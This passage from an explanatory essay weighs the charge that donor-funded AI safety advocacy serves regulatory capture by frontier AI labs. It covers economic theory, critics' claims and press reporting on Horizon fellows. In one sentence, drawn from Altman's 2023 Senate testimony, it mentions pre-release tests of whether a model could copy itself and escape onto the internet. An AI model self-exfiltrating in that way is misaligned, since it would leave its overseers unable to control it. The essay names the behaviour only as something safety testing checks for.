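# The charge that donor-funded AI safety advocacy serves regulatory capture

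## What is regulatory capture, and what exactly is alleged?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Critics usually accuse companies and the agencies that oversee them, but since 2023 some venture investors, officials and academics have made a version of the charge against philanthropists. They say donors who fund AI safety lobbying are helping the leading AI companies, knowingly or not, because the rules the lobbyists want would make it harder for rivals to enter the market.

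The companies in question are the frontier labs, which build the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. The lobbying comes from safety groups, non-profits that research or campaign for rules against severe AI risks and depend largely on donors. Many of those donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Its donors were early funders of AI safety. The largest philanthropic funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of the suspicion arises because some of the donors have also had money in the labs.

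### Why an industry might want rules

The classic explanation of why companies would ask for regulation, despite often complaining about it, is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Most people now associate the idea of regulatory capture with him, although his article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

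Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. He thought control over entry was usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to split it with every new refinery. Stigler hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not let in a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

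An industry can also use regulation to burden a competitor. Stigler tested this idea on truck weight limits, which every US state had by the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had an interest in low limits. Across 48 states, Stigler found that limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed less with railroads over long distances. Together, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

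Economists call the general tactic "raising rivals' costs". A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more and the company earns more from the business it wins from them than it spends on complying. Fixed compliance costs almost automatically place a heavier burden on smaller competitors, relative to their revenue. Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on testing and paperwork. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $10 million.

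Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the view of Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, that rules that favour large firms can still have real benefits for health or safety. American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and an established firm can bear that expense far more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Evidence that an AI safety rule burdens small developers more heavily would therefore show a drawback, which would have to be weighed against any safety the rule provides.

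Stigler's own article gives a reason to doubt that large incumbents get their way as regularly as his famous line implies. Under the oil quota, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. An assessment fifty years later in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, two leading critics of loose talk about capture, add that agencies overseeing a single industry have become far less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation, so the old picture of incumbents securing barriers to entry fits poorly. A dedicated AI licensing agency would be a single-industry regulator,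 though, so the older worry may apply more there than elsewhere.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory does not obviously account for people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, accounted for them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He recalled reviewing proposed regulations for the government and finding, to his surprise, that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

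Yandle returned to the theory sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). He argued that durable social regulation needs both groups, since neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He added that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists care mostly about the principle. In his account, the US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal. Yandle's signs of such an alliance include grandfather clauses (exemptions for those already in the market), stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

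The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" analogy to AI in 2023. Analysts at R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, likewise cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

A sincere advocate could end up serving an incumbent. Suppose a safety group campaigns for licensing, a rule under which a company needs government permission before it builds or releases an advanced model. The group wants dangerous models kept off the market. It might accept either a $50,000 licence or a $50 million one, and may well prefer whichever looks stricter. A frontier lab cares a great deal about the difference, because the expensive licence would keep out smaller competitors. If the lab's lawyers settle the details while the safety group makes the public case, the group gets the licensing rule it wanted in a form that also protects the lab. This can happen without the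 group taking the lab's money or even talking to it. The group will also monitor enforcement for free, a service that Yandle thought important to real bootleggers.

Bootleggers can subsidize Baptists, and Yandle's reading list includes a 1990 paper by J. F. Shogren on the "optimal subsidization" of one by the other. But the theory doesn't require a subsidy. This matters for the AI version of the charge, whose proponents often treat the donors' finances as central to the case.

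The theory's weakness is that it fits too many cases. Yandle himself remarked that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once one knows to look for them. Almost any rule with a public justification will profit some company, so finding a company that profits is weak evidence of why the rule exists or whether it does good.

### What would count as proof

That is roughly the complaint that Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, make about the whole literature. They define capture as a result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it ought then to do three things:

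- Set out a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted, and meant to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss argue that benefit to the industry is not enough to show capture, because it could be a coincidence, a result of bureaucratic drift or mistakes, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Their example is American limits on cotton dust in factories. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier against newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might equally have survived through inertia, because American law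 is hard to change, or because the public liked it.

Statements of intent also need careful reading. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make the commission useful to themselves. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads controlled the commission. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it records what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted. It doesn't show what the commission went on to do. The same caution applies to an AI executive's praise for licensing or a donor's email.

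For AI, the hardest requirement to meet is defining the public interest, because people disagree about how large the risks are. Someone who expects catastrophe will accept a good deal of market concentration to avoid it, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will accept none. Moss's co-author suggests in ProMarket that the public interest can be read from the statutes Congress has passed. That helps in judging an agency, but much less when the dispute is over which statute to pass.

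Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation (or with a wholly new regime), from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is common, and they object to treating any sign of capture as grounds for deregulation. They allow that groups other than the industry can capture regulation, for instance activists who value safety more than the public does. A critic might say this of AI safety groups, but that would be a different accusation from the one that they serve the labs. Evidence for one could count against the other, because activists who impose their own priorities on the labs are not acting on the labs' behalf.

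### Capture by payment and capture by outlook

The simplest way for an industry to get what it wants is to appeal to somebody's material interest, as when a company hires a former official, contributes to a campaign or pays for a research centre. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak describes another route. He asks why American bank regulators spent two decades before 2008 loosening rules in ways that suited the banks, and finds self-interest an incomplete answer. Many regulators seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the public. He argues that they came to believe it partly through pressures that had little to do with argument or evidence. People more readily adopt the positions of those they see as members of their own group, those they regard as having higher status, and those in their social networks.

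The dispute over AI includes both kinds of accusation. One is that grants buy positions. The other is that donors, lab employees and safety advocates move in the same circles and have come to see the world alike, without anyone being paid to. The second is more plausible as psychology and much harder to test, as ProMarket notes of cultural capture generally. People may share a belief because of social pressure or because they looked at the same evidence. Even with the banks, Kwak thinks some of the deregulation is hard to defend but declines to call all of it capture, because much of it fell within the range of plausible disagreement at the time.

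Kwak wrote about officials. Donor-funded safety groups don't make law, so applying his account to them requires an extra link. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call this indirect capture, which occurs only when industry influences an intermediary, such as a think tank, university or newspaper, and that intermediary then influences policymakers.

### What policy experts feared in 2024

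The same work contains one of the few systematic attempts to find out how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. They spoke with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and researchers, people at American think tanks and advocacy groups, grantmakers at a foundation, and a few Europeans. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence, said which mattered most in AI policy, and gave examples. The researchers then sorted the answers by channel.

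| Channel of industry influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and promotion | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selectively releasing facts | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to prestige or technical expertise | 7 |
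| Media capture | Influence over journalists and outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and personal favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying official or standards-setting work | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with submissions | 1 |

Most of the experts worried that industry would secure weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Stigler's story. Some worried that it would secure lopsided rules, which serve certain public goals and neglect others. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were sceptical. One said that regulatory moats were not yet a goal because developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, but the labs' growth since then has made that reason outdated. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. That argument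 holds for would-be rivals at the frontier, but it is weaker for a small company that adapts an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download), because a badly drawn rule could still cover that company.

In one of the interviews, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which spares them new expense while forcing competitors to meet the same standard. This is close to the mechanism that critics allege, but most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time.

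This is useful evidence against the assumption that AI companies naturally want heavy regulation, but it cannot settle the charge against the donors. The sample was small and not random. Wei and colleagues also limited their study to corporate influence and excluded other special interests, so the absence of philanthropy from their findings is not evidence for or against the charge. They question the sincerity of some talk about capture where companies make accusations that suit their own interests, and they cite Andreessen's venture firm among the examples.

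Other researchers are more alarmed about the classic danger. *AI safety and regulatory capture*, a paper in the journal *AI & Society* (August 2025), argues that AI safety offers "enormous potential" for powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly through regulation. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the paper bases this on the subject's technical complexity, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few firms, and finds existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate. This argument about vulnerability to capture is a good reason to look closely at who drafts the rules, but it would apply even if no donor had ever funded a safety group.

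*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by the AI accountability research group AIAL, gives a larger count. The researchers listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The count measures how often the articles reported conduct that fits a pattern. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, each case would still need evidence that the conduct changed policy for the worse.

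### The charge in five claims

Critics tend to present the case against donor-funded advocacy as one story. It contains at least five claims, each of which could be true or false on its own:

1. The donors have financial or personal ties to the frontier labs.
2. The donors' money shapes what the safety groups say.
3. The rules that the groups seek would burden new entrants more than incumbents.
4. The labs want those rules.
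5. Rules that governments actually passed had that effect.

Each claim requires different evidence. Investment records and tax filings can establish a financial tie. Influence is harder to prove, because donors fund groups they already agree with, so a group can share its donor's views without either having changed its mind. Stronger evidence would be a group that changed its position after a grant, or went quiet about a lab in which its donor had a stake. Whether a rule burdens entrants depends on the exemptions, fees and any compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which the rule covers a model) in its text. The labs' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their speeches, and a law's effects can be observed only once it is in force.

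Proving a financial tie therefore leaves most of the charge unproven. A donor with shares in a lab has a motive to protect it, but may have cared about AI risk before buying them. The groups the donor funds may hold their views regardless of who pays, and the lab may be fighting the bill those groups support. In that last case, the donor would have a formal conflict of interest, but the company would get no visible benefit. If each of the five claims were 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 per cent.

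The charge does not always need all five, however. If safety groups and labs back the same rule for their own reasons, and the rule shuts out smaller companies, they form Yandle's alliance even if donors and labs have no ties. A critic who argues this way can concede that every advocate is honest and every grant was made in good faith. But the critic still has to address the text of the rules, the labs' real position on them, and the public interest, because the public might gladly choose a rule that keeps a few start-ups out of the market if it also prevents a disaster.

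## Who has made the charge, and in what forms?

The charge took its present shape after Sam Altman, chief executive of the frontier lab OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing system. On 16 May 2023 he testified before a Judiciary subcommittee, where Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

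To anyone who had read Stigler, this looked like a textbook case of regulatory capture, because the company most people thought was ahead had asked the government to control entry to its market. The senators seemed pleased. Lindsey Graham, who had compared AI with nuclear power plants, told Altman he was on the right track. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

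The rest of the hearing fits the textbook account of capture less well, because support for strict rules did not consistently match company interest. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a small scale. He suggested requiring licences only above a threshold, which Congress could define by compute, the easier method, or by a list of dangerous capabilities, which he thought more accurate. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older technology giant, opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising current AI, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products.

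Altman's exemptions don't remove the worry. They would protect a start-up only while its models stayed below the threshold. Once it had raised enough money to train a model as capable as OpenAI's, it would need a licence, and OpenAI would probably already have one. Open-weight models near the frontier raise a further problem, because a regulator can withdraw a licence but can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. The exemptions would help small developers a good deal, but they would do little for a serious challenger, the kind of company an incumbent has most reason to fear.

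The hearing is poor evidence of what OpenAI wants now, though critics still cite it. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked for American technology. Fortune (2025) described this testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance.

### The investors' version

Three weeks after the 2023 hearing, Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was still citing two years later. He sorted the supporters of AI regulation into Yandle's two groups. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In his view, the bootleggers often win, even when the Baptists are sincere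 and right.

Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank banking law. Reformers wanted it to end the problem of banks that were too big to fail, but the same banks are now much larger. The example is a fair warning that well-intended laws can fail, but it's weak evidence of capture. American banks had been merging since the 1980s, so we can't tell from their growth after 2010 who got their way in the law. Altman also doesn't fit the picture of a chief executive enriching himself very well, since he had told the Senate that he held no equity in OpenAI, though the company's investors had plenty to gain.

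Andreessen then extended the accusation to some apparent Baptists, who he wrote were really bootleggers because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets paid them to attack AI. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. His links for this passage included a Stanford report on AI, a Brookings article, a non-profit's financial records and a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed the Stanford link and found that the researchers had described many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

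The logic also has a problem, because Andreessen had defined a bootlegger as someone who profits when a rule keeps out competitors, and a researcher on a grant doesn't profit in that way. The researcher may have a financial reason to keep people worried, but that reason would be the same even if the resulting law broke up OpenAI. Andreessen mentioned "wealthy donors", including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, as members of what he called an AI risk cult. He was treating them as believers and did not accuse them of protecting an investment.

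He proposed letting large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they could, with no government protection for the large companies and no regulatory barriers to open source. He thought existing criminal law already covered the bad uses of AI that people worry about. In a way, he also disclosed his own interest, ending by saying that he and his firm were thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they could.

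Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark made a narrower case that September, at a conference tied to the technology podcast All-In. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, described him getting the audience to shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. Gurley had learned this from Benchmark's investment in Tropos Networks, which made wireless equipment that would have let cities offer free wi-fi downtown. Gurley said that hundreds of mayors were keen, but that Verizon and Comcast then sent lobbyists to the Pennsylvania legislature, which passed bills protecting the two companies from such challengers, and that other states followed.

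The Tropos story, if Gurley told it accurately, includes most of the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for: named companies, an effort to change the law, an enacted law and a competitor that suffered. He offered much less evidence about AI. He showed a headline about Altman's testimony and said incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat".

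Some evidence suggests that competition shaped OpenAI's view of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that open-sourcing very powerful AI would be unwise, but conceded that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. Altman (2023) likewise wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI offered its most powerful models as services partly to protect its intellectual property. Both men were explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, and neither statement shows that the company wanted the law to make other developers do the same.

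Gurley called for "massive transparency" about money in politics and praised Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. His broader advice was to stay away from Washington. The entrepreneur Steve Blank argued in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (2023) that this was bad advice for start-ups in regulated markets.

### Ng, LeCun and the defence of open models

Andrew Ng was one of two well-known AI researchers who took up the charge in October 2023. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and had taught Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider quoted him as saying that lobbyists had used this fear as a weapon. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" but said he supported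 "thoughtful regulation".

Ng was more careful in writing. In a statement to the Senate, he granted that some people who promote fears about AI are sincere, then listed incentives to exaggerate, starting with those of large companies. His letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) asked governments not to ban open-source software or stifle its development.

Taken literally, the claim that companies are "creating" the fear fits poorly with the dates. Andreessen himself remarked that some of the people who worry about AI say they have studied the subject for decades, which would mean they started well before there was any market worth protecting. Companies could still exploit a fear they didn't invent. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that compared the risks of AI with those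 of pandemics and nuclear war. A critic who already suspected the executives could easily come to suspect the organiser too.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, distinguished more sharply between companies and scientists. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he told the *Financial Times* on 19 October, as PYMNTS reported in *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Ten days later, according to Futurism, he wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying". DailyAI reproduced more of the post, in which LeCun told fellow scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research and development. He feared that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control everything people see online.

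LeCun accused the executives of bad faith and the scientists of helping them by mistake. He wanted governments to regulate AI products and leave research alone. Meta had an obvious interest in that policy. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that the company might want to make its free models a standard platform, like Google's Android for phones, and earn money from services built on them. It also made the reasonable point that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere and may have shaped Meta's strategy himself.

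Some critics hold most of this position without accusing anyone of lying. In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail to make people safer and would concentrate power. He recommended openness and wide consultation instead. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, told TheWrap for its article *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that people who fear AI catastrophe could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms".

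### Critics who want more regulation

Investors who allege capture usually want fewer rules, but some academics who fear it want more. They include Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how outsiders can audit AI systems, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint covered issues such as discrimination by algorithms, privacy, and a person's right to know when an automated system has made a decision about them. These academics want governments to deal with harms that AI is already causing. Politico's October 2023 reporting on AI safety donors took up the same concern.

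They argue, as Andreessen does, that a licensing regime built around hypothetical catastrophes could entrench a few approved companies. They also argue that focusing on these catastrophes distracts legislators, who have limited time and technical help. Hearings on machines that might escape human control leave less time for software that wrongly rejects job applicants. Meanwhile, a lab can welcome strict rules for a product it hasn't built yet and keep selling its current one unregulated.

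Altman's testimony partly supports this second argument. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what sort of licensing he meant, he replied that it was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks), which he said might take a long time. But in the same answer he backed a rule requiring labels on generated images. Marcus told the senators to fund research on both short-term and long-term safety. Interest in one kind of harm doesn't always come at the expense of the other. To prove distraction, a critic would need to find a measure on present harms that lawmakers dropped because they turned to catastrophic risk instead.

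The academics' version of the charge is also in tension with the investors'. Rules against discrimination or for mandatory audits cost money too, so someone who objects to AI safety rules only because compliance is expensive should object to many of the rules that Raji and Venkatasubramanian favour. The academics can answer that these rules are worth the cost because the harms are demonstrable, but that disagreement is about which risks are real and has little to do with capture.

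### The White House against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of All-In, made the charge while serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark had just published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, describing himself as both hopeful about the technology and frightened by it.

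Sacks had more to support the charge than the accusers of 2023 did. Anthropic had repeatedly opposed the administration's push for preemption, in which federal law would block state AI rules for ten years. It was also the only major lab to endorse California's SB 53, which requires developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. OpenAI said it could accept the bill, but only after it had passed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

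But this record fits the charge poorly. If SB 53 were a barrier protecting the leading labs, more than one of them would probably have asked for it. The other labs' reluctance weakens the claim that incumbents are acting together, though it doesn't clear Anthropic, since a company can also seek an advantage over its large rivals. Calling one company "principally responsible" is also a strong claim. By a16z's own count, legislators across all 50 states and in Congress had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and Sacks did not show that Anthropic was behind most of them.

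Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and would have preferred a single federal standard, but had supported SB 53 because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry, and compared them with the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that modest rules now would make a frightened public less likely to demand the kind of restrictions that held back nuclear power.

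Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, covered the second week of the quarrel. Amodei published a long statement on what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies, and pointedly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman is a partner at the venture firm Greylock, which by his own account had invested in Anthropic, so his endorsement deserves as much scepticism as an attack from an investor in its rivals. Two years earlier he had joined Andreessen in signing a statement in support of Llama 2, which suggests that not everyone who likes open models sees Anthropic as an enemy.

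Sacks answered Hoffman with an accusation about his funding of lawsuits against Trump, and the exchange told readers little more about SB 53.

### The renewed charge in 2026

The argument started again on All-In in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. Gavin Baker, an investor who runs Atreides Management, said people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks observed that Amodei had not personally denied it. The quotation is second-hand and from unnamed people, and the denial comes from an employee, so neither is much use as evidence.

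Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, summarised both sides of the more useful exchange, which was about policy. Sacks compared an AI regulator with the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for testing and approval, and a disadvantage in competing with China, which would not accept the same limits.

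Amodei replied that it depends on what the regulation contains. He said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported, he said, exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or cover only the most advanced models. He expected AI to concentrate economic power anyway, because computing is so expensive, and wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models". In another passage, which mtslive quoted, he argued that people who equate regulation with capture underrate the "decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes".

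This directly answers the complaint about small companies, and anyone can check it against the text of the bills. But exemptions for small firms don't help a challenger that has just grown too large to qualify. Sacks's complaint about delay would also stand even if every start-up were exempt, because he was objecting to slower releases by the leading labs too. That may be a good reason to oppose an agency, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agency would benefit those labs, since delay helps them only if their competitors are delayed longer.

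Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He pointed out that large restaurant chains find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works for companies that build products on existing models, but less well for frontier developers, since entering that market takes billions of dollars and it may never have more than a handful of companies.

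In September, Anthropic shareholder Joe Lonsdale made the charge at a Reuters event in Austin. Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and now runs the investment firm 8VC, said that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could produce an oligopoly with control over policy. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he was criticising efforts by people close to the two companies to fund outside groups that campaign for stricter AI rules. He accepted that safety is "a real thing" and said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic.

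Lonsdale is a more credible witness than most because he spoke against the rules even though he would gain from them if they protected Anthropic from competition. But his firm has also backed many other technology companies, so his interests are mixed.

### Where the versions part company

| Accuser | Main target | Bad faith or bad effect? | Policy wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Lab executives; paid researchers and activists | Bad faith in both, with sincere believers as cover | No barriers to open source; enforce existing law |
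| Gurley | Leading AI companies | Bad faith | Open models; disclosure of political money |
| Ng | Large technology companies | Bad faith, though some worriers are sincere | "Thoughtful" rules, but no licensing |
| LeCun | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Bad faith in companies, honest error in scientists | Regulate products, not research |
| Howard | Licensing proposals | Bad effect | Openness and wide consultation |
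| Raji and Venkatasubramanian | Labs and the focus on catastrophic risk | Mainly bad effect | More regulation of present harms |
| Sacks | Anthropic | Bad faith | No state patchwork and no AI agency |
| Lonsdale | OpenAI, Anthropic and funders close to them | Mainly bad effect | Caution about rules driven by fear |

The companies are the main target in nearly every version, and almost all the allegations of bad faith concern them. In the 2023 statements, no one accuses a philanthropist of funding safety groups to protect a stake in a lab. The accusers also disagree about the remedy. Given proof that a licensing law would entrench OpenAI, Andreessen would reject the law, while Raji might ask for a different one.

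Their interests also vary. Investors in start-ups and an executive at a company that gave its models away had a financial stake in the outcome, and some of them have spent money on AI politics. This is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. Carpenter and Moss's tests apply equally to accusations from billionaires and professors.

### How the charge moved from companies to non-profits

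The accusation against donors and safety groups grew partly out of the one against companies, and Andreessen's remark about grants was an early step. Other writing from his firm, a16z, still blamed the companies. Martin Casado, a partner there, gave the Senate a statement with a section headed "Regulatory Capture by Large Tech Corporations". Another a16z article mentioned "well-funded organizations concerned with existential risk" as one party in a shouting match that could drown out legitimate worries about capture, but it didn't say the organisations were working for the labs.

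Collin McCune, also of a16z, went further in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025). He blamed much of the pressure for regulation on advocacy groups that take money from "large philanthropic networks and legacy corporations that benefit from stifling competition", and added that the groups' backers often have a vested interest in slowing down competitors. He gave both kinds of funder the same motive. An established corporation has an obvious reason to want fewer competitors, but McCune didn't explain why a foundation would. It might, for example, own shares in a lab or have a founder who works at one. He named no donor, grant or group. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone, which would exclude most of what safety groups ask for, whoever funds them.

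In October 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts on X and criticised effective altruists and the "AI safety industrial complex", as Nolan reported. He accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in" national rules through California. Sacks had accused a company of seeking commercial advantage, whereas Krishnan complained that non-profits allied with the left had too much political influence. That could be true even if every lab disliked the resulting policies. Krishnan's charge resembles the capture by activists that Carpenter and Moss allow for, and it requires separate evidence.

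Lonsdale's version is the most specific about money. He objected to campaigners receiving funding from people close to OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone with the groups' financial records could find out who those people are, how much they gave and what the recipients then lobbied for.

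## What did the press investigations find?

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and later articles on the subject borrow heavily from it. He reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, who work in a government office or think tank for a year or two while an outside organization pays their salary. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that, in Bordelon's words, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group of fellows.

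### The Horizon fellows

The fellows worked in some of the offices that mattered most for AI law:

- Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators whom majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity.
- Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed AI licensing with the Republican Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came straight from a job at OpenAI.
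- The House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State all had current or former fellows.
- Others worked at think tanks, including the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

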